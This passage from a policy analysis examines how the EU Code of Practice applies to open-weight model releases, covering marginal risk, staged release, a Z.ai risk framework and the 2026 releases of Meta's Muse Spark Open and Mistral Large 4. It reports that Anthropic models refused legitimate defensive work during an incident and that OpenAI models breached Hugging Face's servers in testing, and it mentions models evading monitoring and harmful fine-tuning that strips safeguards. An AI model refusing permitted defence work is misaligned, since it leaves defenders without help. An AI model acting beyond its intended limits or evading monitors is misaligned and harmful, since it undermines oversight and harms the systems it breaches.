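Few developers have published anything comparable. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025, each from a different developer. Six developers mentioned curating training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing its model against harmful alteration. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways to trace altered copies.

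The survey cannot show that these measures were absent, because developers may use safeguards without documenting them. But a signatory has to justify its mitigations to the AI Office, so undocumented ones would be of little use under the Code.

At least one of the ten, Z.ai, has since used a staged release. When it released GLM-5.3 in 2026, it first gave vetted security partners controlled access, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account comes from a framework that Z.ai co-wrote. Staging gives a provider more evidence and more time to change its mind, but it does not make the published weights harder to alter.

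Some technical options fall between open and closed release. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, tie it to approved hardware, or encrypt the model so that it works only on inputs the developer has prepared. Current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than frontier models.

### The marginal-risk argument

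OpenAI also assessed the marginal risk of gpt-oss, meaning the risk it would add to that posed by models already available. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, one more makes little difference, and withholding it would lose the benefits of openness while barely improving safety. On most biology tests, another open model scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to biological capabilities but would not significantly advance the frontier.

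The comparison was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same harmful training. That training might have improved them too, so the real difference may have been smaller than the table suggests. This possibility strengthens OpenAI's conclusion.

The main objection is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher than its predecessor on a test of dangerous skills, and every developer considers three points negligible. After ten releases, the best open model scores 30 points higher, but no developer has judged its own release to be risky because each compared its model only with the previous one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in the second *International AI Safety Report*. Wallace and colleagues accept it too, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

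The estimate of marginal risk also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, assuming that a determined attacker could use jailbreaks to extract most of o3's knowledge. If o3's safeguards block more than OpenAI assumed, an open model of equal ability gives attackers help they could not get from o3. Comparing the raw capabilities of an open and a closed model can therefore understate the marginal risk.

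Under the chapter, a provider could argue that harm which would have happened anyway does not result from its model. This argument is relevant to estimating the risk, but Commitment 4 requires the model's risks to be acceptable, and an existing model used as the baseline may itself pose an unacceptable risk that nobody assessed. Marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists, can therefore support a provider's case but is a poor substitute for an absolute limit.

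### Irreversibility and the shrinking gap

When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made its closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering, it restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss had more than 3 million monthly downloads from the repository Hugging Face. Repositories can delete a dangerous model, which deters casual users, but determined users can find or keep copies.

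A provider must judge how dangerous its model could become as attackers acquire better tools and training methods. The chapter requires that risks "will remain acceptable", which is much harder to ensure for a model that nobody can withdraw.

The capability gap between open and closed models is also shrinking. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of open ones on prominent benchmarks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at several months. OpenAI began treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as having High biological capability in July 2025. If dangerous skills follow the same pattern as general benchmarks, open models would have reached a similar level by mid-2026. That is only an extrapolation, but it means that a provider cannot assume the result for gpt-oss holds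 for a newer model.

A short lag between closed and open models can also help, because closed models give open-weight developers some warning of what open models will probably soon be able to do. But a shorter lag gives society less time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) is the most detailed attempt to adapt risk management to open weights. Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, wrote it with the Chinese developer Z.ai. It accompanies a general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. For models of intermediate risk, the general framework relies on three controls: checking who the users are, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy it. Tse and colleagues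 say that developers lose all three once they release the weights.

They therefore recommend stricter triggers before release. A capability that would be tolerable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one, and developers should assess what a well-resourced attacker could extract through fine-tuning. The framework sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips or maliciously fine-tunes the model.
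- **Yellow:** the developer should restrict or stage the release, for instance by admitting only vetted researchers or hosting the model itself.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend the release.

The green zone nearly reconciles the two readings of Measure 5.1. A developer may publish a model with weak safeguards only if the model would be acceptable without them. But the framework sets no numerical limits of its own, so developers still have to decide what is acceptable.

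Tse and colleagues also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models ahead of the closed frontier need the most intensive evaluation and outside audits, while those well below it need lighter measures. This reintroduces the problem of a moving baseline, because a model with the same dangerous skills needs less scrutiny as the frontier advances. To address this, they propose that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

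The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework leaves loss of human control out of its list of risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. It does adopt red lines on loss of control from the general framework, so a model that crossed one could not be released. But the EU chapter requires every signatory to assess this risk, whether or not openness increases it, so a signatory that followed only the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework would have a gap in its assessment.

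The omission is also questionable in substance. If an open model behaves dangerously, nobody can switch off every copy. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers who build on an open model inherit its flaws, including any ability to evade monitoring.

### Low and high dangerous capability

A model can exceed the compute threshold and still have limited dangerous capabilities. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is now well behind the frontier. If thorough tests show that such a model remains acceptably safe after harmful fine-tuning, its provider can meet the mitigation commitments on either reading. Weak refusals then matter little, and the benefits of openness, such as independent research and local adaptation, may outweigh the remaining risk. The provider would still need a safety margin and have to reassess the model if new tools made it more capable.

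If a model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, no published safeguard has been shown to keep it safe against a capable attacker who has its weights. On the strict reading, the provider would therefore have to withhold the weights. The contextual reading leads to almost the same result, because the provider cannot argue that the model has little dangerous capability, staged release ends once the weights are published, and a low marginal risk does not show that the absolute risk is acceptable. Filtering the training data could change this, but only by removing most of the dangerous capability, which the provider would have to demonstrate with worst-case tests that include outside information and tools.

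Gomes objects that restricting access without offering supervised alternatives pushes people towards less visible providers and tools. His evidence includes chip smuggling and employees' use of banned AI services, which concern export controls and workplace rules rather than decisions to withhold a dangerous model. The objection is stronger where an equally dangerous open model already exists, because one provider's restraint then achieves little. Where none exists, withholding the weights prevents attackers from downloading the capability.

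## What have Meta, Mistral and open-source advocates said and done?

Mistral has signed the Code and Meta has refused to, yet both published the weights of a large new model in October 2026. Most of the big American developers have signed. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, along with the European companies Aleph Alpha and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. As of January 2026, Meta was the most notable company to have declined.

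### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. In *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, Kroet quotes him as saying that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also agreed with European business leaders that such rules would "throttle" the development of frontier AI in Europe and hold back the companies that build on it.

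Kaplan objected to the Code as a whole, which also has chapters on transparency and copyright. His reasons would apply equally to a developer that kept its weights private. If Meta had objected only to the other chapters, it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did.

Both complaints have some merit. Terms such as "sufficiently robust" leave a provider unsure what it has to prove, particularly if anyone can fine-tune its model. The chapter also generally requires independent outside evaluators before release, while the Act's recitals mention internal or external testing. But even without signing the Code, Meta has to meet Article 55, which is vaguer, and persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

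Meta restricted its models in Europe before the Code existed. In July 2024, it said it would keep its coming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, out of the EU because of unpredictable regulation. Its main concern then was data protection law. The use policies for Llama 3.2's multimodal models and for Llama 4 denied the licence to people living in the EU and companies based there, but let them use products that others had built on the models. These terms probably fall short of the "clear and unequivocal" exclusion that would move a provider's duties to someone else, because such an exclusion must also cover integration into products for the EU.

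The transition period gives older Llama models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, until August 2027 to comply. Meta's current model family, Muse, dates from April 2026, so its models get no extra time unless Meta built them on an old training run. Meta has signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which does not cover the risks in the Safety and Security chapter.

### What Meta publishes now

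Meta no longer releases the weights of all its strongest models. The first Muse Spark was closed. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, it still planned to release the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided whether to release those of 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Constantin links this indecision to the AI Act, whose open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. But losing the exemption is a weak reason to keep weights private, because the provider of a closed model has the same documentation duties and must also secure the weights while they are unpublished. A better reason would be the difficulty of showing that an open model's risks are acceptable.

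On 15 October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active for any one token. It kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, cited security and performance. The chapter's mitigation commitments would often lead a provider to publish a weaker model and withhold a stronger one, but so would wanting to sell access to its best product.

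Meta's safety process looks similar to the Code's in outline. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that open weights raise their own considerations and that Meta gave the model extra safety training for that reason. Meta evaluated the model for the most severe risks under its own framework and found that the model met the thresholds for release. It published a model card with detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

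In the announcement, Meta reports "strong safeguards" and encourages developers to fine-tune the model further, but does not say whether the safeguards still work after fine-tuning. It also shows that the model can run on two Apple desktop computers, without a server that Meta could monitor. Four platforms offered the weights for download on the first day, so even a prompt recall would have involved several companies.

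The announcement does not mention the EU or the Code. Because Meta has not signed the Code, it does not have to send the AI Office a Model Report in the Code's format, but Article 55 still applies if Muse Spark Open has systemic risk and is on the EU market.

### Mistral's signature and Large 4

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was among the European business leaders whose complaint Kaplan endorsed. In an open letter in early July 2025, they asked the EU to pause the AI Act's main obligations for two years. They were objecting to the Act and its timetable rather than to the safety chapter, and Mistral later signed the Code.

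Mistral's largest model since then is Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters. Mistral opened the model to the public through an API on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by the end of the month (*Introducing Mistral Large 4*). *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the planned date as 27 October, but the weights came out on 29 October.

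During those 23 days, Mistral provided what the chapter describes as staged access. It invited cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities to attack the model in realistic settings, and gave them a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. Mistral did not present safety as the reason for waiting, and it also used the time for further reinforcement learning, in which a model gets feedback on its attempts at tasks and learns to favour what works.

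The extra training limits what the preview can show about safety, because the public downloaded a more capable model than users had first tried. Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28 percent in the preview to 41 percent at release. Unless Mistral's partners also tested the later version, their findings may understate its risks. Mistral had also announced the release date before the testing was finished, although it could presumably have postponed the release if the testers had found something serious.

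### Whether Large 4 has systemic risk

It is unclear whether the Commission treats Large 4 as a model with systemic risk, but published figures allow a rough estimate of its training compute. Large 4 uses 49 billion parameters for any one token. By the Commission's approximation, applied to active parameters, it would reach 10^25 operations after:

10^25 / (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 34 trillion training tokens

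Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active parameters, would need about 40 trillion training tokens. Both figures are more than twice what Moonshot used for the first Kimi K2, but they are not implausible for a model released in 2026.

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors, which could easily have taken it past the threshold. If each performed about 10^15 useful operations per second, a plausible rate for these chips, the cluster would reach 10^25 operations in about 30 days. Compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating synthetic training data also counts toward the threshold. Large 4 therefore probably exceeds it if Mistral used the full cluster for much more than a month, but confirming this would require knowing how long the training run lasted.

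*Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) describes Mistral's licence for the model as a modified version of the permissive MIT licence that requires any company offering the model as a service to obtain a separate commercial licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, this kind of condition rules out the open-source exemption even for a model without systemic risk. The previous model, Mistral Large 3, had the standard Apache 2.0 licence, according to the European Open Source AI Index.

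### Mistral's safety evidence

Cyberattacks are one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, and cybersecurity is one of Large 4's main selling points. Mistral reports that the preview solved 93 percent of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. The preview also scored 82 percent, the highest of any model, on a test that requires reproducing a real software vulnerability and then patching it. Several leading closed models scored near zero on that test because they refused the task.

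Mistral's main published evidence of Mistral Large 4's safety is how often the model refuses harmful requests. *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* reports the average refusal rate on the cyber-related prompts of three public tests. It also gives scores on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which measures how well models find, reproduce and patch vulnerabilities.

| Open-weight model | Refusal of malicious cyber requests | Cyber Index |
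|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% | 51% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 94% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 87% | 36% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 84% | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% | Not given |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | Not given | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not given | 57% |

The refusal rates apply to the models as released. Maier points out that anyone can fine-tune away the safety training, and these figures don't measure how hard that would be. Maier also reports that Mistral saw some cyber misuse in its live traffic and is adjusting the model's guardrails, which it can do only on its own service.

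A signatory has to produce more than these results. If Large 4 has systemic risk, Mistral owes the AI Office a Model Report, which must deal with the limits of its safeguards. The public might never see the report, because the Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Mistral's public evidence would not be enough on its own, but the company may have given the AI Office more.

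### The case for an open cyber model

Mistral argues that defenders need a capable model that nobody can take away from them. Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, says in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". Regulated businesses have reason to care about this because, in June 2026, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks.

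Nolan also describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models breached the servers of the model repository Hugging Face during testing. Hugging Face's team tried to respond with Anthropic's models, but these refused much of the work because of their safety guardrails, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai. This is good evidence that refusals can obstruct legitimate defence, and that an open model can help when they do.

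But attackers also benefit from access that nobody can cut off. The permanence that Stock advertises makes the chapter's duty to withdraw or recall a dangerous model hard to carry out. Vetted access, which Mistral already uses for the version of Large 4 with reduced moderation, is a possible compromise. It would meet most defenders' need for a model that does not refuse, but it would not fully protect them from a provider or government that ends the service unless they could keep the weights on their own machines.

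The marginal-risk argument also favours Mistral. Stock calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but two Chinese open models score higher on the Cyber Index by Mistral's own figures. If those scores reflect offensive skill, attackers could already download a model at least as useful. As with gpt-oss, that supports the case for release but does not show that the risk is acceptable.

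### Hugging Face's objections to the risk list

Hugging Face took part in drafting the Code and published comments on it. The company has a commercial interest in the outcome because it depends on developers sharing models, but it also makes a scientific argument in its comments. It separately objects to the copyright and transparency provisions, mostly over paperwork.

Hugging Face criticised the list of systemic risks as too narrow and too speculative in *EU AI Act* (2024), its response to the Code's first draft. It considered biological and similar threats remote, and said loss of control was not clearly defined. It expected more harm from careless deployment, such as AI-written code causing an outage like the one that followed a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike in 2024. Of the six risks in the draft, it thought cyberattacks and large-scale discrimination had the firmest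 basis.

The chairs later shortened the compulsory list to four risks, dropping discrimination but keeping cyberattacks and the three risks that Hugging Face found least convincing. In *EU AI Act* (2025), on the third draft, Hugging Face argued that those three presented open developers with "an impossible challenge", because nobody can prove they have taken proper care without a scientific consensus on how to measure the risks. It said that a large company can pay for tests that look relevant, while smaller developers depend on shared, well-founded methods. It proposed moving the three risks to an optional list until the Code's next review, but the final chapter kept all four compulsory.

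Events since then have weakened the claim that these risks are remote. Four months after Hugging Face's second set of comments, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology. Hugging Face had also described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, but in 2026 another company's models breached Hugging Face's servers during a test. The breach was far from a catastrophe, and the models belonged to a closed developer, but it is now harder to argue that AI systems acting outside their intended limits are too speculative to assess.

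The criticism of measurement has held up better. Experts still disagree about how a score on a biology test relates to real attacks, and the chapter leaves it to signatories to define their own risk tiers. But even if the chairs had accepted Hugging Face's proposal, Mistral would have had to assess Large 4 for cyberattacks, which Hugging Face called the most concrete risk.

### Who should reduce the risk?

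Hugging Face also argued that a model's developer is often the wrong party to prevent harm. The risk of large-scale manipulation, for example, depends on where and how someone deploys the model. The company wanted developers to supply reliable information early, so that independent researchers and the businesses using the model could find and fix problems in context. It suggested that a body independent of developers, such as the AI Act's scientific panel, should coordinate the research.

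This approach suits open models well when the harm is accidental, because a hospital or bank that downloads a model wants it to work safely and can add its own controls. It works much less well for deliberate misuse. An attacker will not add controls and may remove existing ones, which leaves the developer as the last party able to reduce the risk before release.

Hugging Face also worried about the burden on small developers. The drafters expected the systemic-risk rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies. Hugging Face doubted this, because small teams were increasingly reaching state-of-the-art performance by building on other people's open models. It complained that the draft mostly scaled requirements to a model's risk rather than its developer's size.

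The Commission's one-third threshold for modified models partly addresses this concern, since few teams that build on an open model will reach it. The final chapter also lets small and medium-sized signatories ask the AI Office for support with some of the work. A small company that trains a frontier model from scratch would still face most of the same duties as a large one. This is hard to avoid in rules about catastrophic misuse, because the damage an attacker can do with a model doesn't depend on the developer's size.

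### Outside scrutiny

Open-source advocates' strongest safety argument is that publishing models lets independent researchers study them. Hugging Face criticised the third draft of the Code for discouraging developers from sharing evaluations and related data, which the second draft had encouraged larger companies to do. It considered this sharing essential for measuring the disputed risks.

The benefit depends on what developers publish besides the weights. The European Open Source AI Index found no training code, research paper or information on training data for Mistral Large 3. The model card mainly covered how to run it. The *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores developers' disclosures, gave Mistral zero on disclosing the main sources of user data in its training. Researchers can examine such a model's behaviour in detail but have to guess at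 much of how it was made.

Scrutiny after release also comes too late to prevent the release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel would require the developer to provide evidence of safety before release, while Hugging Face wants regulators to have solid evidence of a risk before requiring developers to address it. The two positions mainly differ over who should have to provide evidence when the risk is uncertain. Since nobody can take back published weights, the case for requiring it from the developer is stronger for models near the frontier. For weaker models, outside research can contribute more and a mistake would do less harm.

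### Other providers of open weights

Several other signatories publish weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, and Amazon released its model Ergo on 1 December 2026. Google publishes the Gemma models, which are usually much smaller than its flagship products. Gemma 4 31B would have needed at least 54 trillion training tokens to reach the compute threshold. A signatory that publishes weights only for models this small may never have to apply the safety chapter to an open release.

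No Chinese company was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025, but the Act still applies to DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers if they place models on the EU market. Z.ai at least has the risk framework it wrote with Concordia AI. If Chinese developers do not follow comparable rules in practice, European signatories will bear burdens that their main open-weight competitors avoid, and attackers can use the competitors' models instead.

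### Enforcement

The AI Office made its first formal requests for information in August 2026, about two months before Meta and Mistral published their new weights, so the requests cannot have been a response to those releases.

If both models have systemic risk, the AI Office could check Mistral's Framework and Model Report against the commitments that Mistral signed. For Meta, it would first have to establish how the company's own framework satisfies Article 55, including whether its release thresholds account for fine-tuning by others.
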